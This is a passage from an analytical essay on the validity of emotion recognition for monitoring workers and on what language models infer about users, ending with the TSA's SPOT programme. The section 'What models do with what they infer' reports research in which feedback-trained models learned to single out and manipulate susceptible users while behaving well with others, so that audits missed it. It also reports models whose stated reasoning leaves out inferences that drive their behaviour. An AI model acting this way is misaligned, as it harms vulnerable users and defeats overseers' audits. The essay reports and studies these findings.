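The students did no better than chance on fear. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand read the fear face, a wide-eyed gasp, as a threat or as anger.

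Perception studies also cannot establish validity, because the people in the photographs were usually posing and felt nothing in particular. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend reading "accuracy" in this literature as "agreement". Posed faces also match the predicted expressions far better than faces do during real emotional episodes. When researchers ask people to show how they look when angry, afraid or surprised, the reliability of the match is moderate to strong. Software trained on posed faces may therefore become very good at recognising what people think anger looks like.

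### Professional actors

Ordinary people may be bad at posing emotions, or researchers may give them too little detail. A typical instruction is "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", which may encourage a stereotyped expression. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, instead studied 604 photographs of 155 professional actors from two published books. Each actor had received a detailed scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

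A group of 839 participants read the scenarios without the photographs and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders recorded the action units in every photograph, and the researchers compared each pose with the proposed expression using a match score:

match score = 2 × (action units in both) ÷ (action units in the pose + action units in the proposed expression)

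A score of 1 means the two are identical, and 0 means they share no units. For example, an actor who lowers his brows, tightens his lids and parts his lips shares two units with the four-unit anger expression, which gives (2 × 2) ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.57.

Only fear, happiness and surprise showed both moderate reliability and moderate specificity, with median match scores of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.44. Awe scored 0.63, but it had only two scenarios and failed on specificity. No emotion reached 0.7, the threshold for a strong score. The actors scowled in about 30 per cent of anger scenarios, and about half of their scowls came from scenarios about something other than anger.

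The second figure depends on how common each kind of scenario was, because Le Mau and colleagues measured specificity as the share of matching poses that came from the right kind of scenario. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21 per cent. A scowl therefore raised the probability of anger from 21 per cent to about 50 per cent, a Bayes factor of roughly 3.7. This is slightly stronger evidence than the invented call-centre detector provides. If scowls were equally informative in a workplace where people were angry 5 per cent of the time, about one scowl in six would come from an angry person.

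Stronger emotions produced less clear expressions in this study, contrary to what one would expect. When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, the average share of matching poses that came from the wrong emotion rose from 58 to 77 per cent. Intense scenarios tended to evoke several emotions at once, which may explain part of the increase.

The study's limits could make expressions seem either less or more informative than they are. Still photographs lose the timing of a movement, which may help observers interpret it. But actors convey emotions on purpose, and people may do so more clearly than they express what they feel. The actors also all worked in an English-speaking, North American setting, where the stereotypes should be most familiar, so results from a wider range of cultures would probably support the common view less.

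### Voices and bodies

The call centre listens to workers rather than watching them, which may be the better choice for detecting anger. In one study described in a review by Barrett and colleagues, researchers filmed families at home for four days and looked at situations likely to make a child angry, such as squabbles with siblings or a parent's refusal. The children raised their voices 42 per cent of the time and whined 21 per cent of the time, but scowled only 16 per cent of the time. By the review's thresholds, a raised voice was a moderately reliable sign of anger and a scowl was not reliable at all. But these were children at home, whereas an employee whose pay depends on sounding pleasant has reason to control her voice. The 42 per cent figure also does not show how often the children shouted when they were having fun.

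An employer could also use wristbands to record workers' pulse or sweat. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions and measured responses of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, sweating and other automatic functions. The results did not support the idea that each emotion has its own bodily "fingerprint". In anger, for instance, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Single studies often find patterns that separate one emotion from another, but the patterns change from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and similar participants.

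An earlier review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig found that anger changed several bodily measures in a consistent direction, including a rise in heart rate, according to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*. (PPG, or photoplethysmography, is an optical method of measuring the pulse.) This can be reconciled with the finding above because Kreibig compared anger with a neutral baseline. A heart rate that usually rises in anger can help to tell an angry person from a calm one, but it does not help to tell anger from other states that also raise the heart rate, as a fingerprint would have to.

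Bodily measures seem better suited to distinguishing broad states than specific emotions. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, past research links heart rate mainly to how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and sweating and pupil size mainly to arousal (how activated a person is). Data from a wristband might therefore support the claim that a worker is agitated, but her employer would still have to work out whether she was angry, frightened or in a hurry.

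Researchers are also looking for patterns that unfold over time. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports that certain bodily states were more common during some emotional film clips than others. But every participant saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. The participants were also all healthy older adults, most of them white and highly educated. The result is promising but far from a working method of detecting emotions.

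### The case for richer expressions

Dacher Keltner, a psychologist who has done much to develop basic emotion theory since Ekman, agrees that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds to every experience of an emotion. Keltner and colleagues argue that tests based on six faces measure the wrong thing, and they propose more than 20 expressions that combine the face with the head, gaze, posture and voice. The expression of embarrassment, for example, includes a controlled smile, a turn of the head away and down, and sometimes a hand touching the face. Software that analyzed only the mouth would detect a smile and might classify it as happiness.

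In a commentary on the 2019 review, Jessica Tracy and co-authors wanted researchers to measure faces, bodies, voices and head movements together, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. If they are right, the results for faces alone are weak partly because the studies left out the other signals. Barrett and her co-authors had already written in the review that the evidence for the newer expressions has the same weaknesses as the evidence for the old ones. Few studies have measured the newer expressions as people spontaneously produce them, and few have tested how people in remote societies perceive them.

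In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues went well beyond posed photographs, using neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. One network scored the faces for 16 kinds of expression, and the researchers compared these scores with what was happening in the video, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70 per cent of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. This is hard to explain if facial movements are random or if expressions are entirely different in each culture.

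But the network had learned its labels from observers, so when it scored a face as showing "triumph", it was predicting what raters would call the face. Nobody had asked the people in the videos what they felt. People may also smile at weddings because guests are expected to, much as the judo winners smiled at their audience. The study is therefore good evidence that faces vary with situations in similar ways around the world, but an employer can't use it to work out how often a worker who looks angry is angry.

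### What better systems would have to achieve

Software that recognises emotion from video first detects movements and then infers an emotion from them. By the time of the 2019 review, software matched expert FACS coders more than 90 per cent of the time under ideal laboratory conditions. It did worse on everyday images. In a 2017 competition that tested 38 algorithms, accuracy fell below 83 per cent. The F1 score, which combines the share of movements the software caught with the share of its detections that were right, was below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two years after the review, Le Mau and colleagues still used human coders because the available software systematically miscoded some movements. These results are old for a fast-moving technology, and there is no reason to think a machine can't detect a lowered brow. But perfect detection would not make the inference more reliable, because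 the link between scowls and anger was weak even when human experts coded the actors' faces.

Combining several signals could improve the second step. Suppose, as before, that workers are angry on 5 per cent of calls, and that an employer wants nine in ten flags to be right. A flag would have to raise the odds of anger from 1:19 to 9:1, which requires a Bayes factor of 171. A detector that caught 85 per cent of angry calls could wrongly flag at most about one in 200 of the others. A scowl has a Bayes factor of only about 3.7. But the factors of independent signals multiply, so four independent signals as good as the actors' scowls would give a factor of about 187, which is enough.

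Combining signals from the face, voice and body helps most when they are independent, meaning that they fail for different reasons. A worker who is rushing to finish a call may speak loudly, breathe fast and have a racing pulse. Because all three signals respond to the same agitation, each adds little to the others, and the system will assign high confidence to a wrong inference about her. A vendor would have to demonstrate that its signals are independent.

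Context is a more promising addition. Le Mau and colleagues asked a second group of participants to rate the actors' faces, either alone or with the scenario. Ratings of the two together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone, and of 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. For every emotion except anger, the scenario contributed more than the face. The researchers also used an algorithm to group the scenarios by their full emotional profile instead of by the usual categories. Many of the resulting groups had more consistent faces than the standard emotions did, although the most consistent groups mostly contained only two to four photographs. Actors seem to make similar faces in similar situations, and a system with information about the situation could use that.

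But a system that knows the context may need little information from the worker's face, voice or body. If the software detects that a caller has been swearing at a worker for ten minutes, it can label her angry without analysing her voice, and it may often be right. It would also give the same label to a colleague who stayed calm through the same abuse. A fair test would compare the full system with a version that receives only the context, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to the voice.

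Calibrating a system to each person addresses another weakness. Barrett and colleagues recommend that scientists study individuals in depth across many situations, recording their faces, voices, movements, bodies and surroundings over time and asking them to describe their own experiences. A system built this way could learn that one worker always speaks loudly and that another goes quiet when she is angry. It would need many honest reports from each worker.

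The way researchers test such systems can also make them seem more accurate than they are. As *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains, scientists who train emotion classifiers typically start with fixed categories such as anger and fear, choose film clips or music meant to evoke typical cases, and favour material that separates the categories well. A classifier that succeeds on such material has learned to sort clear examples, but most moments in a working day are less clear-cut.

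### Whether the failure is temporary

In their article for ARTICLE 19, Marda and Jakubowska claim that emotion recognition can never work. They rely partly on the 2019 review, which they cite as finding "no reliable relationship" between facial expressions and inner states. This overstates the result. The review found a relationship that was weak but better than chance, and it explicitly rejected the view that facial movements are meaningless. Marda and Jakubowska also cite a warning from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, that these tools may never work. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open the possibility that the tools could work.

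"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" concludes that attempts to read inner states from facial movements alone, without context, are at best incomplete and at worst invalid, "no matter how sophisticated the computational algorithms". The face does not contain the missing information. If people scowl both when they are angry and when they are concentrating, a sharper image of the scowl won't show which state caused it. Products that rely on facial movements alone will therefore probably always fail.

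They are much more open to systems that measure more. They suggest that facial movements recorded in enough detail and in context "may serve the diagnostic purpose" that buyers are looking for. They call it premature to draw conclusions about feelings from the technology available in 2019, which leaves open whether later technology could support such conclusions.

The ground-truth problem limits how certain anyone can be about a detector's accuracy, but it does not prove that detectors must fail. A defender of the stronger claim could cite it to argue that no test could ever show a detector to be right, but the same argument would prevent anyone from showing that people can tell when their friends are angry. It would also undermine the complaint that the software's flags are often wrong, because if nobody can establish what a worker felt, nobody can establish that the software misread her.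 A critic who makes that complaint has already accepted that the worker's own account, or some other standard, is good enough to judge the flags by.

Barrett has since developed a more radical view, that no single signal has an emotional meaning of its own. A scowl means something only in combination with everything else going on in and around a person. If that is right, there will never be a universal anger detector that works on any face or voice. But Barrett also maintains that emotions are physically real and that scientists can study the whole combination of signals, so the theory does not rule out a system that learns how one person behaves in one job.

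A lasting ban based only on validity would require ARTICLE 19's claim to be true of every system the ban covered, including systems that combine signals, take account of context and adapt to each worker. The evidence does not establish this, but it does support a lasting rule against treating an isolated facial movement as proof of an emotion. For other systems, it supports a prohibition until a vendor shows how often the system's flags are right by testing it on the employer's own workers and comparing the flags with those workers' confidential reports.

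## What language models infer about the people they talk to

People who talk to a language model describe their situation in their own words, sometimes over many months, and the model can draw on all of it. This gives the model much of the information that a facial-expression detector lacks. A user model is the information about a user that an AI system holds or computes and that shapes its replies. Some of it may be stored in a file the user can open, and some exists only as numbers inside the system while it produces a reply.

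### How a model comes to hold a user model

Suppose the call centre gives its workers a chat assistant for looking up procedures. After a bad call, a worker types "third one today who just screamed at me. where is the refund form again". She says outright that customers have been shouting at her. Her topic roughly indicates her job. Her style, with no capitals and an "again" at the end, suggests haste or irritation, although she may always type like this.

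The assistant may also have stored information from earlier conversations. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, describe how this works in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software includes the user's account e-mail address in the text the model receives, and its memory files accumulate facts about the user. A model can also come across a name in settings or personal files it has permission to open.

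The rest of the user model is harder to see. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in dozens of layers, mixing in information from the earlier text. When the model starts to reply, the activations for the end of the worker's message contain a compressed version of the earlier text that helps determine what should come next. If that includes signs of frustration, they can make the reply shorter or gentler, even though the word "frustrated" appears nowhere.

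Language models can learn to make inferences about their users without being programmed to. A model first learns to predict the next word in human-written text, which it does better if it picks up who is writing, in what mood and for what purpose. Developers then train it further to produce replies that people rate highly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that this further training naturally leads models to represent their users internally, because replies that suit the reader earn better ratings. In their example, a user who has mentioned the Eiffel Tower asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro.

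A model that made no such guesses would be a poor assistant. It could not decide whether to give prices in euros or yen, or how much to explain to a beginner. It would especially need to infer intentions, since answering a question usually means working out what the person wants. Designers of dialogue systems have known this for decades. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) traces the problem back to plan recognition, in which software inferred a user's goal from their actions, and to later systems that chose what to say by weighing possible user states that their designers had listed. *Mind Modeling* (2026) similarly proposes that current systems keep explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, and revise them as evidence comes in. But the user model in a language model's activations comes from training, and nobody has listed its contents.

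### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers can try to read such a user model with a probe, which is a simple classifier that they train on the activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built an early example for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to read four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable set of real conversations, so they had language models play users with assigned attributes, which produced 13,900 conversations. To the end of each one they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last word. The probe for each category then calculates

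p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The x values are the activations, the θ values are the probe's weights, learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A high p for "female" means the activations resemble those from conversations with users labelled female. The probes' best accuracy on conversations not used to train them ranged from 94 per cent for gender to 98 per cent for age.

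These figures look less impressive beside a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without any access to the model's activations, and it reached 92 to 98 per cent. Garg calls this the floor, and measures a probe by how much of the remaining distance it covers:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, for example, a probe that scores 0.97 has covered 40 per cent of the distance between them. All of Chen and colleagues' scores for these probes fell within the margin of error of the floor. The role-played users had been told to make their attributes show, so the attributes were evident from the text. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. Other probes pass the same test easily. In one study of whether models represent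 truth, probes trained on statements comparing numbers scored 97 per cent on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues got better evidence by changing the activations. They pushed the activations towards one category of user or its opposite, then asked the model questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched the pairs of replies to the categories for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. The effects were sometimes unpleasant. Before the change, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

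They also showed the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat and tried it with 19 people. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Someone who guessed "woman, 18 to 64, college-educated" every time would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were aged between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Accuracy over all turns was higher for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

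One of the men noticed that the dashboard showed him as female and that the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The dashboard apparently reflected how the model was treating him, even though it had his gender wrong.

### What the model assumes and what is true

Later researchers separated what a model infers about a user from what is true of the user. Choi and colleagues use the term "revealed belief" for the user attribute that a model's behaviour implies. To find it, they add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and check which attribute the reply implies. They then train a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations. They tested it on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. For a small Llama model, the decoder's answer matched the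 participant's stated gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73 per cent of the time.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extended this approach to mental states. Their 13 attributes include the user's intent and whether the user seems neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. They showed a model about 58,000 inputs, roughly half of them real chats and the rest adversarial prompts, and recorded how it answered multiple-choice questions about each user. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. Since the second copy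 had no other information about the user, its correct answers must have come from the 128 numbers.

The researchers also compared probes trained on real conversations with probes trained on artificial ones, in which the user states an attribute or gives a stereotyped hint. The scores in the table are averages over all categories, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Trained and tested on artificial cues | Trained on artificial cues, tested on natural conversations | Trained and tested on natural conversations |
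|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A probe trained on artificial cues learns to detect those cues. An auditor who tested it only on other artificial cues would conclude that it worked almost perfectly, and then miss most of what the model infers in ordinary use.

Even the last column does not show whether anyone was stressed or angry. The study counts the model's own answers as correct, and Holmov and colleagues state that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. If the call centre's assistant treats a calm worker as furious, a perfect probe will output "angry". The researchers say that nobody should use the extracted readings to make decisions about individuals.

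Anthropic has tried to read activations without choosing the attributes in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A better reconstruction indicates that the description contains more information about the activations. The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian, although its output had not stated this. The researchers traced the problem to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

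These descriptions often contain false details too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more trustworthy than specifics, especially if they recurred at several points in the text. A description such as "the user is angry" is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove even that the model has inferred anger.

### How accurate the inferences are about people

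Models are quite good at inferring facts about people from their writing. In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. The answers counted as correct came from people who had read the same profiles, so the study mostly measured whether the model could match a careful human reader. But these attributes could at least be checked against documents such as payslips or passports.

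Personality is harder to infer. Peters and Matz, whose results Horiuchi summarises, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from people's old Facebook posts. The correlation between these estimates and the users' own questionnaire answers averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 by trait.

A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation between people. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an employer who used the estimates to decide whether applicants were above or below average on a trait would be right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the tenth of applicants whom the model rated most neurotic, about 21 per cent would belong in the top tenth, twice as many as in a random selection. That could be useful to an advertiser who wants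 slightly better odds over a million people, but an employer who rejected that tenth as unusually neurotic would be wrong about nearly four in five of them.

The correlation is no higher than the 0.31 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between emotions and the predicted facial expressions. The first figure concerns lasting traits and the second passing states, so they do not show that text and faces are equally informative. Still, the result shows that access to someone's writing does not guarantee accurate inferences. Peters and Matz used older models, and newer ones may do better. Questionnaires are also imperfect, which limits how high the correlation could go.

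Records collected over time can reveal changes within one person. According to Horiuchi, Balliu and colleagues used smartphone data gathered in the background to predict how the severity of people's depression rose and fell. The method compares people with themselves, which avoids mistaking a habitually quiet person for a depressed one. The study suggests that a ban limited to inferences from what people say or show on their faces would leave out a good deal.

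Other researchers predict feelings from a language model's activations. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) tested ways of predicting how pleasant or aroused a writer's emotional state was, and how much empathy and distress the writer felt, both at a given moment and on average. A summary of the writer's history was rarely the best predictor on its own, but adding it to the activations for the current text gave the best results. This is some evidence that a record of past messages improves predictions when it supplements the current one.

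Neither the Facebook study nor the phone study tested live conversation. The closest evidence comes from the comparison of outsiders' emotion labels with writers' own, in which language models agreed with the writers moderately at best.

*Why This and Not That?* points out that a correct inference about a person's state may still leave out the reason for it. Someone may drop a subject because it is irrelevant or because it is painful, and a system may represent both cases the same way. If the worker stops answering the assistant's questions about her bad calls, her silence does not show whether she is upset or just busy.

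### Age and distress detection in deployed products

Companies also make some of these inferences deliberately. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active and how they use the service. Age is not a mental state, but the system similarly infers something it cannot observe from patterns in behaviour. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions meant for minors, so OpenAI has chosen to risk restricting some adults rather than treating minors as adults. Adults can lift the restrictions by verifying their age, but a worker wrongly labelled as angry would have no comparable document to disprove the label.

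Detecting distress is closer to the call centre's problem. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is a very large number of people, but a tiny base rate. Suppose a detector caught 95 per cent of these users and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others. These error rates are hypothetical and probably generous. Out of 100,000 users, the detector would correctly flag about 142 and wrongly flag about 998, so roughly one flag in eight would be right.

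This may still be good enough if a flag only leads the chatbot to respond more carefully and mention a helpline, but it would be far too unreliable if the company told the user's employer. The estimate of 0.15 per cent also comes from OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

### What context does to the validity ground

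In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues objected mainly to inferring emotions from facial movements alone, so their criticism does not apply to conversation in the same way. In the call-centre example, the assistant can use the fact that a customer has just screamed at the worker, and perhaps also how she types on a quiet day. She may simply write "I'm furious". She could be exaggerating or joking, but inferring anger from her own statement is very different from inferring it from the pitch of her voice.

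Emotion recognition products are moving in the same direction. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) describes a shift from systems trained on still, posed photographs to systems that combine video, sound, text and bodily signals and include more spontaneous behaviour. Prégent holds that a "fully functional" version does not yet exist, but is realistic enough to ask what would be wrong with it. If such systems keep improving, the claim that machines can never tell what people feel will become harder to defend. That claim is already weak for a system that people talk to about their feelings.

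The modest validity ground is easier to defend. A correlation of 0.29 is too weak to count as knowledge about an applicant, and a score of 0.70 for predicting a model's own opinion is not evidence about a worker. Like voice software that is given the context, an assistant that infers a worker's frustration from a customer's screaming may have detected nothing about the worker herself.

As with the voice software's flags, the case for a ban depends on how the inference is used. If the assistant wrongly infers that the worker is frustrated, apologises needlessly and finds the form, the mistake does little harm and she can tell it that she is fine, so a ban would be an odd remedy. The case is much stronger if the assistant writes "seems frustrated" in a file that her supervisor reads.

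### What models do with what they infer

A user model can change a reply without the user noticing. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a risky request depends partly on the intentions it attributes to the user, even when the request is the same. In Chen and colleagues' study, some participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male on the dashboard. One of them, a woman, said she was sad that the settings that produced a better answer did not match her.

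Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while varying the user's name in a memory file. They used 280 identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. On borderline requests, Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely than average to show suspicion when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, and 14 points more likely when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. Most of the average effects were small, at one or two points, and the researchers did not find them obviously harmful. But suspicion is a judgement about someone's intentions, and it changed with the user's name even when the request was the same.

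Training can also make a model use such judgements against the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a random sample of conversations would have shown mostly good behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show how often this happens in products.

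This result supports a concern raised in *Language Models Model Us*, an earlier online post, which argued that a deceptive system needs a good model of its listener to avoid saying things the listener won't believe. It is less clear how much tailoring arguments to a person's traits helps with ordinary persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added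 less than one percentage point on average, while training models specifically to persuade made much more difference.

The larger study gives the better estimate of the typical effect, which seems to be small. Participants in both studies supplied the personal information themselves, so neither study measured the effect of using moods or weaknesses that a model had inferred. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as it would have in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

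### Why an unstated inference is hard to forbid or detect

An inspector can ask to see the label that the call centre's voice software produces, but the assistant's inference about the worker may never become a label. The inspector could ask the assistant what it has inferred, but its answer would be a poor guide. A model that declines to guess may still have information that affects its replies. When Choi and colleagues asked a larger Llama model to guess users' gender in real conversations, it was right at most 26 per cent of the time, while their decoder was right 47 per cent of the time using the same model's activations. They suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

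Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is also of little help in detecting what they infer about the user. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, had done so in 30 per cent of cases in a related test. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 per cent, although the user's identity still affected their behaviour. Telling a model not to mention its inferences could therefore make the problem worse by removing evidence of them without stopping them.

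An inspector with access to the model's activations could use probes. Access requires the developer's cooperation or an open model, and the inspector must also decide which attributes to look for.

The remaining option is to study behaviour, for instance by changing one detail about the user and comparing the replies. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes UMPeek, a method that recovers information an assistant has stored about a user by observing the assistant's choices, without access to its records. An inspector could use such a method to detect a hidden inference, but so could a colleague with access to the worker's account. In the study, defences that reduced the influence of stored information on the assistant's choices made that information harder to recover but could also remove useful personalisation.

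Deleting a single forbidden inference is difficult because doing so can change others. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in a Llama model's representation of its user, the target changed in 78 per cent of tests, but the other 12 attributes changed 37 per cent of the time on average. In all three of their models, the representations of a hostile tone and of bad intentions were almost the same. A legislator might want to forbid an assistant to infer that a worker is angry but require it to notice that someone is planning harm. In models like these, the two inferences may be too closely connected for a developer to remove one and keep the other.

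## Harm from wrong inferences

Suppose the call centre's software labels a calm worker as angry. The error does not harm her if nobody reads the label, but it does if her supervisor treats the label as a measurement and cuts her bonus. She can appeal, but the recording shows that her voice was loud, and her only evidence that she felt calm is her own word. Her employer may discount that, because an angry worker would have the same reason to claim she was calm.

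Many errors never reach an appeal. EPIC (2024), a privacy research group in Washington, told the Dutch data protection authority that people often do not know a system has assessed them, particularly when they apply for jobs or school places. Buyers may not know a product's weaknesses either, because sellers advertise it deceptively. EPIC also describes a microphone system for detecting aggression in American schools. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2019 that cheering, loud laughter and coughing could all set it off. A guard who answers that alarm can see within seconds that a student only coughed, but a supervisor who reads "angry" in a monthly report has nothing to check it against.

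### Emotion scores for Black and white faces

Errors do more damage when they keep falling on the same people. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared the emotion scores that two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, gave to 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. Microsoft later retired its product's emotion features. The players were all men of similar age and build, wore similar clothes and looked at the camera, which removed many of the ordinary reasons for their scores to differ.

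On average, Face++ scored Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's product scored them three times as contemptuous. In The Conversation, Rhue compares Darren Collison, who is Black, with Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave their smiles almost the same score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 27 per cent angry and Hayward 0.13 per cent angry.

The gaps remained when Rhue matched players by how much they smiled. They appeared at every level of smiling with Face++, but with Microsoft's product they appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

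The study tests whether the software treats similar faces alike, which doesn't require knowing what the players felt. Nobody asked them, so the study cannot show which scores were wrong. A defender of the products could reply that faces matched on smiles may still differ in other movements, such as a lowered brow, but would then have to explain why those movements differed by race in posed portraits. The results are from 2018 and cover two products, so they are not evidence about any system on sale now.

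An average error rate can hide bias between groups, as well as errors concentrated on one loud worker. If a detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of calm calls for one half of the workforce and 30 per cent for the other, its vendor can truthfully report an average of 20 per cent.

### Behaviour detection at American airports

The airport programme that Marda and Jakubowska cite is Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran. Its officers judged passengers by eye and used no software, but the programme is unusually well documented. The main source is *Aviation Security* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2012, about 3,000 officers worked at 176 airports, and the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

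The officers scored passengers on 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, usually after observing them for less than 30 seconds. Passengers who scored above a first threshold had to undergo a pat-down and a search of their belongings while officers questioned them. This took 13 minutes on average. If a passenger scored above a second threshold, the officers called the police, who could question, detain or arrest the passenger. Someone who was merely afraid of flying had to go through the search to show that her bag held no weapon.

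GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged from behaviour were right about 54 per cent of the time, roughly the same as guessing. If they were equally accurate with liars and truthful people, their judgement that someone was lying would multiply the odds that the person was lying by only about 1.2 (54 ÷ 46).

The Department of Homeland Security's own study found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. GAO replied that the comparison was unfair because officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers picked for their behaviour also began the search with points already against them, so they were more likely to reach the second threshold and meet a police officer who could arrest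 them. Most of those arrests were for reasons such as outstanding warrants or public drunkenness, which are weak evidence that the officers had recognised an intention to attack an aircraft.

GAO also reran the department's analysis of individual signs. Of 41 signs, 18 were more common among passengers who proved high-risk on at least one measure, and 20 were more common among those who did not. Some signs could fall in both groups because there were several measures. GAO considered the underlying data unreliable, so this is weak evidence that any particular sign misled officers.

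Five of 25 randomly chosen officers told GAO that colleagues at their airport were profiling passengers by race, national origin or appearance, and seven more officers contacted GAO with similar concerns. GAO could not confirm or refute these claims, partly because the referral database had no field for race. In a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely than random passengers to face further questioning, but the difference disappeared when researchers compared the selected passengers with others of similar physical appearance. The researchers attributed the original difference mainly to profiling.

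No law banned SPOT, but according to GAO, Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget in 2015 until the agency reported its evidence. The TSA shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence, which supported eight of the signs. Most of the others were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. The TSA stopped running SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017, ten years after it began deploying it.

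### Facial analysis in job interviews
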